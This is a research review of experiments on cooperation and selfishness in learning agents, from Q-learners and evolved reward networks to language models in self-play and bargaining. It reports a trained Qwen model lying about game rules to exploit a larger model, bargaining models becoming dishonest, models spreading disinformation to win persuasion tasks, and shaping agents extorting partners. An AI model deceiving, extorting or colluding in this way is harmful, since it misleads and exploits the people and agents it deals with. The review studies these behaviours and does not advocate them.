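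In the 7, 5, 3, 2 game, an agent that thinks its partner will match its move with probability m, whichever move it chooses, expects 2 + 3m from cooperating and 7 − 4m from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The probability is easily high enough with an exact twin, but it might not be with a different model from the same developer.

This resembles homo moralis, which cooperates because of its preferences. But the embedded agent cares only about its own reward, and cooperates because of what it believes about its partner. It would defect if it learned that its partner was a stranger with quite different habits.

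Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come to play approximately a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs about the universe, including its similarity to others. The proof requires each agent to have given the true universe some probability from the start. They construct a prior that meets this requirement, but the agents are idealisations that no computer could run exactly. An agent can also stay wrong about what would follow from moves it never makes, because nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. For example, twins that always defect might never find out that if one had cooperated, the other would have too.

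The theory may still be relevant to language models, which learn in pretraining to predict actions and observations together. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers then usually apply reinforcement learning that learns from past rewards without using these predictions to anticipate how others will change. If that training follows only the effect of the model's own action on its reward, holding the other player's action fixed, it will reward defection against a twin whatever the model originally believed. A model might therefore begin self-play disposed to evidential cooperation and lose that disposition when trained on its own reward, which would fit reports of language models turning greedy in self-play.

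### Q-learners that reach cooperation

The one well-understood exception to the rule that self-play on one's own reward leads to defection requires a repeated game. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of estimates and remember only the previous round. They proved that the copies can start by always defecting and learn Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

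Their conditions rule out the payoffs used so far, so let the reward for exploiting a cooperator be 6 instead of 7, and let each round count 0.8 times as much as the one before. Defecting together for ever is then worth 15 and cooperating for ever 25. Suppose the learners start with these estimates: after mutual defection, 19 for defecting and 17 for cooperating, and after mutual cooperation, 23 for defecting and 22 for cooperating. Without exploration, learning goes like this:

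1. Both copies defect and earn 3 a round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 19 towards its true value of 15. When it drops below 17, both copies switch to cooperating in the same round.
2. Each earns 5, but both still rate defection higher after mutual cooperation, so they defect again. They alternate between the two outcomes while that estimate sinks from 23 towards about 19.4. When it drops below 22, they stop defecting after mutual cooperation.
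3. Both now cooperate every round. Their estimate for doing so climbs towards 25, and they have no reason to change.

The copies escape from defection because they share a table and so switch to cooperation together. The shared table has the same effect as shared random numbers in the one-shot game. A copy that switched alone would have earned 2 and learned that cooperation is bad. Once the copies have reached Pavlov, ordinary incentives keep them there if the next round counts more than half as much as the present one. A player that defects once earns 6 instead of 5, then 3 instead of 5 in the next round, before cooperation resumes. With a temptation of 7, the gain and the later loss would both be 2, so Pavlov would be unstable if players discounted the future at all.

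The starting estimates must be "optimistic", valuing cooperation after mutual defection above the true value of defecting forever, and must also fall within certain upper limits. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, breaking any one of these conditions prevented the learners from reaching Pavlov. Exploration must also be rare, because it breaks the synchrony and makes Pavlov less rewarding. Learners that made a random-looking departure from their preferred move 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. With small but positive exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the learners will, with high probability, reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern of step 2.

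Bertrand and colleagues also tested small neural networks. They first trained each network for 500 iterations against a random player, which taught it to defect, and then let it play itself while exploration gradually fell. These networks also reached Pavlov, after about 6,000 iterations. The proof relies on the two players being copies, but earlier simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that separate Q-learners also play Pavlov most of the time, with spells of other strategies in between. Whether policy gradients behave similarly is an open question. The result requires memory. For averaged Q-learning without memory, Banchio and Mantegazza found no equilibrium in which the learner rates cooperation above defection.

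If Pavlov defects by accident against a player who always cooperates, it keeps defecting because the two players' moves differed, and it earns 6 a round while its partner gets 2. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates every other round and averages 2.5 while the defector averages 4.5. Pavlov therefore exploits generous players, can be exploited by selfish ones, and cooperates best with other Pavlov players.

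Cooperation between learners can also harm outsiders. Bertrand and colleagues use the word "collude" because two sellers who would both profit from high prices face the same dilemma. Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms in the German petrol market raised profit margins only where several competitors had adopted them.

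## Experiments that evolve preferences in small agents

The outer loop of population-based training, which replaces weak agents, may not overcome selfish learning in the inner loop unless it can also change what agents find rewarding. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let the outer loop change this. Their experiment is old and used tiny networks, but it still appears to be the closest anyone has come to running the economists' loop on agents that learn.

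### Evolving a reward for other players' success

Groups of five agents moved around a small grid for 1,000 steps at a time and earned a point for each apple they picked. They played one of two social dilemmas:

- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water away from the apples. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing altogether. Somebody has to leave the apples and clean, which earns nothing.
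- In Harvest, apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby. Agents that pick as fast as they can soon strip the field, and the group ends up with fewer apples.

In both games, an agent could also tag another player, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its moves and learned by a policy-gradient method. Most also had a reward network with just two hidden units, which added an internal reward to the points from the game. The reward network took the recent earnings of all five players as input, so the internal reward could rise when the other players earned more, fall, or stay the same.

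Population-based training changed the reward network, which learning left fixed. It copied the networks of high-scoring agents within a population of 50 and occasionally shifted a weight by 0.1. The ranking counted only points from the game, so an agent that enjoyed helping got no credit for its enjoyment, as in the theory.

Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom and who owned the reward network. To form sorted groups, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank.

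| Matching | Reward network | Group score in Cleanup | Group score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Sorted | None | No better | No better |
| Sorted | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five players | Very high | Very high |

(A score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible.)

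Wang and colleagues report that under random matching, separate reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish. This is roughly what the theory predicts when σ is near zero, because a network that made its owner clean would mostly have benefited four strangers.

Sorting alone also failed. Population-based training copied policies as well as rewards, so it could have spread the policy of an agent that happened to clean. But each agent trained for four million steps before it could be replaced, which was presumably long enough for selfish learning to eliminate the cleaning. Once the outer loop could also change the reward, learning favoured cooperation.

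In Harvest, agents with their own reward networks tagged each other more than agents that shared one. Competition for rank hardly explains this, because tagging barely improves an agent's score relative to its average rival. In a pool of 50, a tag takes 1 point from the tagger and an average of 1.02 from each of its 49 rivals. The agents may have been punishing greedy pickers or driving rivals off the apples, but we can't tell which from the number of tags alone.

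### Sorting on behaviour and sorting on type

In Alger and Weibull's model, an individual's type determines its chances of meeting each kind of partner, and behaving differently doesn't improve those chances. Wang and colleagues instead grouped agents by their behaviour. In Cleanup, the program counted how many steps each agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, so an agent could get better partners by cleaning more.

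Pairing players by their last move gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. In the 7, 5, 3, 2 game, a cooperator that defects once is paired with a defector in the next round, so it faces the same trade-off as it would with a tit-for-tat partner.

The learners in the experiment could not respond to this incentive because the program regrouped them between episodes and they gave a move little credit for anything that happened more than a few hundred steps later. The incentive could still affect evolution, which ranked agents on scores averaged over many episodes. An evolved liking for other players' success may therefore have compensated for the learners' short-sightedness, and that would have benefited a selfish agent as much as a kind one.

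In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, so a clumsy agent or one that others had tagged would also have ranked as cooperative.

The shared reward network is a clearer case. In every episode, the program drew one reward network from a separate population, gave it to all five players, and scored it on the group's total return. Each network was therefore grouped only with copies of itself, so σ is 1 for the network, even though the program picked the policies at random. The theory then predicts that selection will favour whatever preference works best when everybody has it. Scoring the group's total probably mattered less than sharing the network. A random member of the group earns one-fifth of the total on average, so scoring the network on that member's return alone would have produced a noisier version of the same ranking.

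The program still copied policy networks according to each agent's own return. A policy that kept picking apples despite the shared reward could have spread that way, but this did not spoil the result. The inner loop again seems to have had the stronger effect, this time favoring cooperation.

The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the network's final layer shrank to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that finding other players' rewards rewarding was enough for agents. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such weights can make an agent value other players' rewards up to a point and value them less beyond it, which would suit a game where others can eat too much.

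So each population evolved a preference fitted to one game. Alger and Weibull's κ, by contrast, stays the same when payoffs change, as long as the matching process stays the same. The published results cover only the game in which each population evolved, so they don't show whether a population from Cleanup would have treated others well in Harvest. The error bands in the graphs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they show the spread among agents in a population, and those agents share ancestors.

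### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

Every reward network received the exact earnings of the other players, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They tried giving the networks each player's expected future earnings instead. This generally worked less well and was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those earnings.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, dropped the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. In Cleanup, and in a game where some players must pull a lever so that others can leave a room, agents using these estimates did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In a version of Harvest, agents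 that saw the true rewards earned a higher group return, but almost all of the extra reward went to one agent.

Mohamed and colleagues chose the social preferences by hand, so their experiment shows that such preferences can work when agents rely on estimates of each other's welfare, but not that selection would produce them. The estimates are also most accurate when all the agents want the same things, because an agent with unusual tastes would judge the others' welfare by its own tastes.

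They also found that the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. Scoring a reward network on the group's total, as in the 2019 experiment, does not penalize that outcome. Earnings in Wang and colleagues' Cleanup groups were less equal than in their Harvest groups, even when the total was high.

### Robots and Hamilton's rule

Wang and colleagues compared random matching with strong sorting and full sharing, but the theory also makes predictions for the values in between. In an older experiment, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) varied assortment in steps. Their paper, *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule that altruism spreads when rb > c, where c is what the helper gives up, b is what the others gain, and r is their genetic relatedness.

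In one simulation, groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connection weights of a small neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot earned c if it kept the reward and nothing if it shared, in which case b was divided among the other seven.

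Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness (r) by cloning. Groups of eight clones had an r of 1, groups of seven clones and one outsider had an r of 0.75, and groups of eight unrelated robots had an r of 0. They ran each combination of five relatedness levels and five ratios of c to b in 20 separate populations. Each of these 500 populations contained 1,600 robots and evolved for 500 generations.

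Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favored neither sharing nor withholding. Robots then shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but the variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other conditions.

The rule held even though the robots violated some of the assumptions behind it. Many derivations assume, for example, that mutations have small effects, but in the two conditions Waibel and colleagues examined, a medium-sized mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40% of cases.

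The program scored each robot on the points it received, so relatedness could affect the result only through which robots were grouped together. Robots also competed to leave descendants against the whole population instead of just their own group, which avoids the problem that competition within a group can cancel the advantage of helping relatives.

When helping has a fixed cost c and a fixed benefit b, homo moralis helps if κb is greater than c. If κ equals r, this is the same threshold the robots evolved. An altruist who gives others' payoffs a weight of r also has this threshold, and so does a machine that has no preferences but has the right setting. The robots were machines of that kind. Their behaviour confirms the theory's prediction, but this game can't distinguish morality from altruism.

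Other robot experiments fit the same pattern. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes one in which a robot could push a small token alone and earn 1 point, or help push a large token that earned everyone in its group 1 point. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots evolved to push large tokens together when there were no small ones, but when both kinds were available, only related robots kept pushing the large ones. Unrelated robots could therefore evolve to work together only when this was also in their own interest.

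*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a sharper contrast. Robots without memory evolved to help often when their partner was always a clone. With random partners, they helped less often than they would have by accident, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

### Writing relatedness into the reward

Running an evolutionary loop around a learning loop takes a lot of computing. As a shortcut, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed giving agents a reward that already matches evolutionary fitness.

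Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) took a similar approach in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They gave each agent a string of genes and added to its reward the other player's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. The 64 Q-learners could recognise individual opponents but couldn't see their genes. Each learned to cooperate with opponents that shared more than a fraction c/b of its genes. Without the added reward, all the agents defected.

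This agrees with Hamilton's rule because the reward gives each agent's altruism exactly the weight the rule requires. Nothing in the experiment evolved, and Rosseau and colleagues leave reproducing populations to future work. They do show, however, that simple learners can treat dozens of opponents differently according to relatedness when they are rewarded for it.

*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) models Q-learners that reproduce and die while they learn, with higher earners more likely to reproduce. The replacement rate determines how long agents live and so shifts the balance between learning and evolution. Varying this rate in agents that inherit a reward network would be a good way to find out how often selection must act to overcome selfish learning.

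### Learners that choose their partners

Choosing partners by their behaviour can produce cooperation without any evolved preference if the consequences reach the learner soon enough. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained Q-learners purely on their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, an agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner, who could not refuse.

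At first, all the agents defected. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. But because cooperative agents were picked most often, they played more games and had more chances to earn from cooperating and to learn to retaliate. Exploitation began to fall steeply at about 5,000 episodes. By about 15,000, the agents mostly cooperated, and the majority played something like tit for tat. Agents paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting.

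Sorting alone had no effect in Wang and colleagues' work, but it was enough here. The most likely reason is that an agent's move here affected its very next encounter, within the period over which it was learning to maximise reward.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when this incentive is strong enough for policy-gradient learners. In their game, cooperating always costs a player c, and a partner's cooperation is always worth b. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random. If an episode lasts two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

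b × V − 2c

where V is the variance of cooperation rates across the population. Cooperating in the first round helps a learner keep a good partner, but a good partner is worth keeping only if others are worse. In a population where everybody cooperates equally often, V is zero and the learners drift to defection.

The variance can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half the population always cooperates and half never does. By this formula, b must be more than 8c, though Russell and colleagues state the looser condition that b must exceed 4c. Longer episodes reduce the required ratio of b to c, because a good partner is then worth more. But as cooperation spreads, the agents become more alike and the incentive weakens, so the average dynamics never reach full cooperation.

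A rule that keeps pairs together only after mutual defection creates the same incentive over two rounds. It traps defectors with each other, while an agent that cooperates always gets a new partner. But defection takes over if pairs always stay together or always split up. The learners in this model remain selfish throughout, and nothing suggests that they would keep cooperating if the rule changed.

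Giving agents more information about their partners can reduce cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, repeated the partner-choice experiment with 32 agents and sometimes showed them each opponent's identity number as well as its last move. When agents saw the number, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters, significantly less than without it.

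Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it needs to learn only how to treat the victim it has picked. Many agents choose a cooperator, which has to learn separately whether to punish each of them. When agents could see an opponent's last five or ten moves, they relied less on its identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%. An identity card with no record of conduct would put AI agents in much the same position as the agents without that longer history.

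Son and colleagues also ran the game without partner choice, on networks where agents met random neighbours. Agents defected more on denser networks. One explanation is that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same kind of strategy twice in a row, so it has less to gain from encouraging a reciprocator.

### Has anyone measured κ?

No published study appears to have estimated κ in evolved agents. The 2019 reward networks could not have expressed it directly, because their inputs were what each player had earned, and κ is a weight on what an agent would earn if the others acted as it does. The networks could evolve altruism, envy or a dislike of inequality, but not the preference that the theorem singles out.

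The nearest estimate is for a language model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play three kinds of two-player game and fitted a utility function that economists had already fitted to people. GPT-4o's κ was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the human subjects, and its aversion to being ahead of the other player was much stronger, at 0.61 against 0.24. Lu and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, since the model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs and may have been following a fixed rule. GPT-4o also did not evolve in these games, so its κ does not test whether selection makes κ equal to σ.

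A direct test looks feasible. An experimenter could make κ an inherited number, let each agent play a copy of itself in a fraction p of its games, and see whether the population settles at κ = p. Altruists can cooperate just as often as these agents in the prisoner's dilemma, so the experimenter would also have to let altruism vary and then move the winners to a coordination game. In that game, altruists can stay stuck on the worse outcome, but agents with a high enough κ switch to the better one.

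Half-trained networks also make mistakes, which an observer could take for preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together for language models, and evolved agents would need a similar analysis.

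## Experiments that train agents by reinforcement in mixed-motive games

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in every social dilemma. Many researchers have trained agents in such games by reinforcement alone, without evolving their rewards or replacing weak agents. Agents trained on their own reward usually learn to defect, even when the game repeats and reciprocity could bring them more reward. Most of the exceptions depend on which partners the agents trained with or on how the learning rule assigns credit.

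### Small networks

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported in 1996 that small networks tended to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reports the same result in richer games. In one of them, Coins, two players move around a small board and get 1 point for each coin they pick up. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points whenever the other picks up a coin of that colour, so the pair does best if each player picks up only coins of its own colour.

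Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents on their own points and others on the sum of both players' points. The table shows average points per game for the agent in the row:

| | Partner trained on summed reward | Partner trained on own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on summed reward | 68 | −56 |
| Trained on own reward | 109 | 2 |

Choosing the reward is itself a prisoner's dilemma for developers. A developer who wants its agent to score as high as possible should train it on the agent's own reward, whatever the other developer does. If both do this, each agent averages 2 instead of 68.

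An agent trained on summed reward also has little reason to resist exploitation, because giving way yields a higher total than fighting back. When it meets a selfish agent, the two earn 53 between them, while two selfish agents earn only 4.

Memory did not solve the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a policy gradient on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average, with agents that remembered the previous round. These agents could have learned tit for tat or Pavlov, but they reliably cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperation better in every single round, so that there was no dilemma left. (The payoffs were hard on cooperators, who lost one and a half times what their exploiters gained.)

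Evolution can do better in such games. A rare tit-for-tat player loses one round to each defector it meets but gains many rounds of cooperation when it meets another tit-for-tat player. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that this argument does not apply to a pair of learners, because each has only one partner and gains nothing by reciprocating until that partner reciprocates too.

They therefore designed a reciprocating agent by hand. It has both a cooperative and a selfish policy and starts with the cooperative one. It estimates how much its partner has gained by not cooperating, and once the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly long enough to wipe out the gain, then returns to cooperation. Two such agents averaged 63 in Coins. A new learner trained on its own reward learned to cooperate with this agent but to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

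### Language models become greedy

Language models might resist this drift, since they have learned from human writing and developers have trained them to be helpful. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against itself and learned from its own reward.

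One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the right answer. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls whose values both could see. The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1.
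2. The players take turns to send one message.
3. Both say how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.
4. Both see the hands and the claims before the next round.

The pair does best by telling the truth and letting the player with the winning hand take everything, which earns each player 50 per round on average.

Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started low and became greedy without first improving.

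For Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the summed reward. The per-round rewards for the agent in the row were:

| | Partner trained on summed reward | Partner trained on own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained on own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

A player with the losing hand gains very little from greed. If it claims all the coins, it gets five of them, worth 5 points, and its partner loses 50. But a policy gradient on the player's own reward includes only the player's gain, not its partner's larger loss, for the same reason that it leaves out the effect of an agent's behaviour on its copies.

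The greedy agents reported their hands honestly, then claimed every coin. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partners also claimed every coin.

A model trained by reinforcement can learn to lie to a partner that is willing to listen. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to outscore the larger one. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by saying, when it held scissors against rock, that scissors beat rock and that the larger model should therefore claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Newer models that reason for longer may catch such a crude lie, but training would then reward the learner for finding a more convincing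 one.

### Building reciprocity into the learning rule

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in which a learner takes account of how its moves will change what its partner does later. LOLA, the method that kept Hutter's transparent agents cooperating, started the field in 2018. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents rediscovered tit for tat. But the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

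Advantage Alignment gets a similar effect by changing only how much credit each move receives. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced it and showed that LOLA relies on the same underlying mechanism. A player's "advantage" on a given turn is how much better the game went for that player from then on than in comparable games. In the version for language models, training works like this:

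1. The program plays a group of games with the same random deals. For each turn, it calculates both players' advantages by comparing each game with the others in the group.
2. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier turns, giving recent turns more weight.
3. It multiplies that sum by the partner's advantage on the current turn and by a setting, β, that controls the strength of the effect.
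4. It adds the result to the agent's own advantage on the current turn. The move becomes likelier if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Here are three cases, with β = 1 and no discounting:

| Agent's earlier turns | Move's advantage to agent | Move's advantage to partner | Credit for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went well (+2) | −1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Went badly (−2) | −1 | +1.5 | −4 |
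| Went badly (−2) | −1 | −1.5 | +2 |

The rule reinforces generosity when things have gone well and discourages it when they have gone badly. In the last row, it reinforces a move that hurts both players. The rule therefore includes both reciprocity and a willingness to take losses to retaliate. Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, agents can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves.

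The rule is still selfish in origin. It assumes that the partner chooses moves more often when they bring it more reward, so an agent can steer the partner by changing the rewards for those moves. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent doesn't need it.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the rule for larger groups that adds up the advantages of all the other players. It uses a single number for the agent's own record, regardless of who caused it. One greedy player could therefore lead the rule to reinforce harm to everyone.

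### How well Advantage Alignment works

With the extra term, Qwen agents averaged 2.96 per round against themselves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation is worth 3. Without it, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.3 with the term and 29.0 without it.

The agents also defended themselves fairly well against greedy partners, earning 26.2 in Trust-and-Split while the partners earned 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, much as learners had with the hand-built reciprocator in Coins.

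However, two of the eight training runs turned greedy. In those runs, the model's outputs gradually drifted away from the required format, which Piche and colleagues attribute to a numerical mismatch between generating text and training on it. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that the extra term preserves every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, so the equations don't rule out greed either.

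The failed runs also complicate the finding that these agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the agents averaged 44.9 and the cooperators 37.1. If the two failed runs, which were greedy, treated cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, they account for the whole gap, and in the other six runs the agents averaged about 43 and the cooperators about 44. In the game with hats, books and balls, the agents averaged 134 and the cooperators 102.7. Excluding the greedy runs on the same assumption leaves roughly 131 and 114, so the successful runs probably did exploit cooperators in that game.

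### Learning to exploit other learners

Later shapers sometimes learned to exploit their partners, as Hutter's LOLA agents did in chicken. *AI Finds A Way* reports that a method called M-FOS independently found a type of strategy that game theorists had only recently identified, in work including Press and Dyson's on extortion.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained a language model to shape an opponent that was itself learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until exploitation was almost complete. The opponent ended up earning 0.1 per step, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. It would have done better by never cooperating, whereas a partner facing Press and Dyson's extortioner does better by giving in.

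In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let training discover the learning rule itself. The rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It came first in a tournament against established shaping methods, both overall and in matches against itself. But 40% of its initial training was self-play in which both players received the average of their two scores. This creates the same incentive as summing their rewards, so the rule's success against itself is weak evidence about what purely selfish training favours.

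### Cooperation from a mixed pool of opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got selfish learners to cooperate without a special learning rule. Their agents were small networks that could remember a whole 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn strategies that based each move only on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

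Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple strategies or kept them but revealed each opponent's identity at the start.

Weis and colleagues took the process apart to explain these results:

1. They trained an agent only against random simple strategies. It learned to work out what it was facing and to switch to the best reply within the same game.
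2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, much as Press and Dyson's extortioner did with simple learners.
3. They paired two extortioners and let both learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and training then reinforced the cooperative moves.

In the mixed pool, the random strategies force agents to stay adaptable, which leaves them open to pressure from other learners. If an agent knows from the start that it faces a learner, it can use a fixed reply instead of adapting, so its partner has nothing to exploit.

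In the partner-choice experiment by Son and colleagues, identity numbers mattered less when agents had a longer memory, but here labels destroyed cooperation even though the agents remembered everything. One likely reason is that these labels separated learners from fixed strategies, whereas an identity number gives no information about how its owner will respond.

These agents are better described as selfish agents that cooperate with partners able to retaliate than as reciprocators. Two of them appear to reciprocate when they meet, but a true reciprocator also cooperates with someone who always cooperates. These agents defect heavily against simple strategies that don't behave like tit for tat, so they would exploit an unconditional cooperator. Their fairness also seems to depend on a balance of power, since the frozen agent that could adapt but not extort ended up with the worse deal.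 This leaves open whether they would behave the same way in a different task.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods. One was a practical approximation of "embedded" agents, which treat their own choices as evidence about others. The other was a standard policy-gradient method, which also produced cooperation, so embedded reasoning isn't necessary for it. But when extortioners trained by the standard method played each other, some pairs cooperated at first and later fell back into mutual defection.

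*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) also points to diversity as a cause of cooperation. In its simulations, entirely selfish learners reached stable and nearly optimal cooperation when some learned faster than others. The different learning rates kept the population's strategies varied long enough for reciprocity to become advantageous, but they could not create reciprocity in a population that started with none.

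### Bargaining for profit

Most real bargaining has no fixed list of moves, and negotiators can lie about what they would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller exchanged messages and offers for several rounds, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Both earned nothing if they failed to agree.

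Training one side moved prices in its favour. Trained buyers lowered the price by 45% of the total gain available from trade, and trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more effective seller training, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

The trained models also became less honest. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and the scores fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. The reward had no term for honesty, and a penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Buyers influenced the price largely through their messages, and in one test without messages, their effect on it almost disappeared.

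When one network learned both roles by playing itself, it became aggressive, favoured the seller and closed fewer deals, which reduced total gains by up to 14% of what was available. Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied only separate bargains, with no memory from one to the next, so training could not reward a reputation for honesty.

Training for profit can also produce firmness without obvious hostility. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models learned to reject poor offers, explain the conflict and propose an alternative. The share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" rose from 3% to 23% in a buying and selling task, and from 2% to 43% in a job interview task. The language was usually courteous, and the paper's term for this behavior is "polite commitment".

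Training can reward agents for misleading others even when they aren't bargaining with anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and the models began to misdescribe products and spread disinformation.

### Team rewards without helping

Rewarding agents for a shared result does not guarantee that they learn to help each other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent had to choose an option without knowing which one was unsafe. Another agent could give up a reward of its own to find out and post a warning.

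Malenfant first tested models without further training, varying how much of the team's reward went to the helper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped almost exactly when helping increased its own reward. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of cases in which helping would reduce its own reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both Claude models correctly worked out which choice would give them more reward.

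Malenfant then automatically rewrote the models' instructions, keeping versions that raised a score based largely on team success. For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while paying for information fell from 51% of cases to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one, and when Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero. A team reward favours helping only as long as the team has no easier way to succeed.

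### The effect of ordinary post-training

Language models enter these experiments with habits from earlier training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages of seven open models: the base model, a version trained to imitate good answers, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

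*The Memory Curse* (2026) had found that language models can cooperate less when they see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues found that post-training strengthens this effect. Showing models forty past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final stage.

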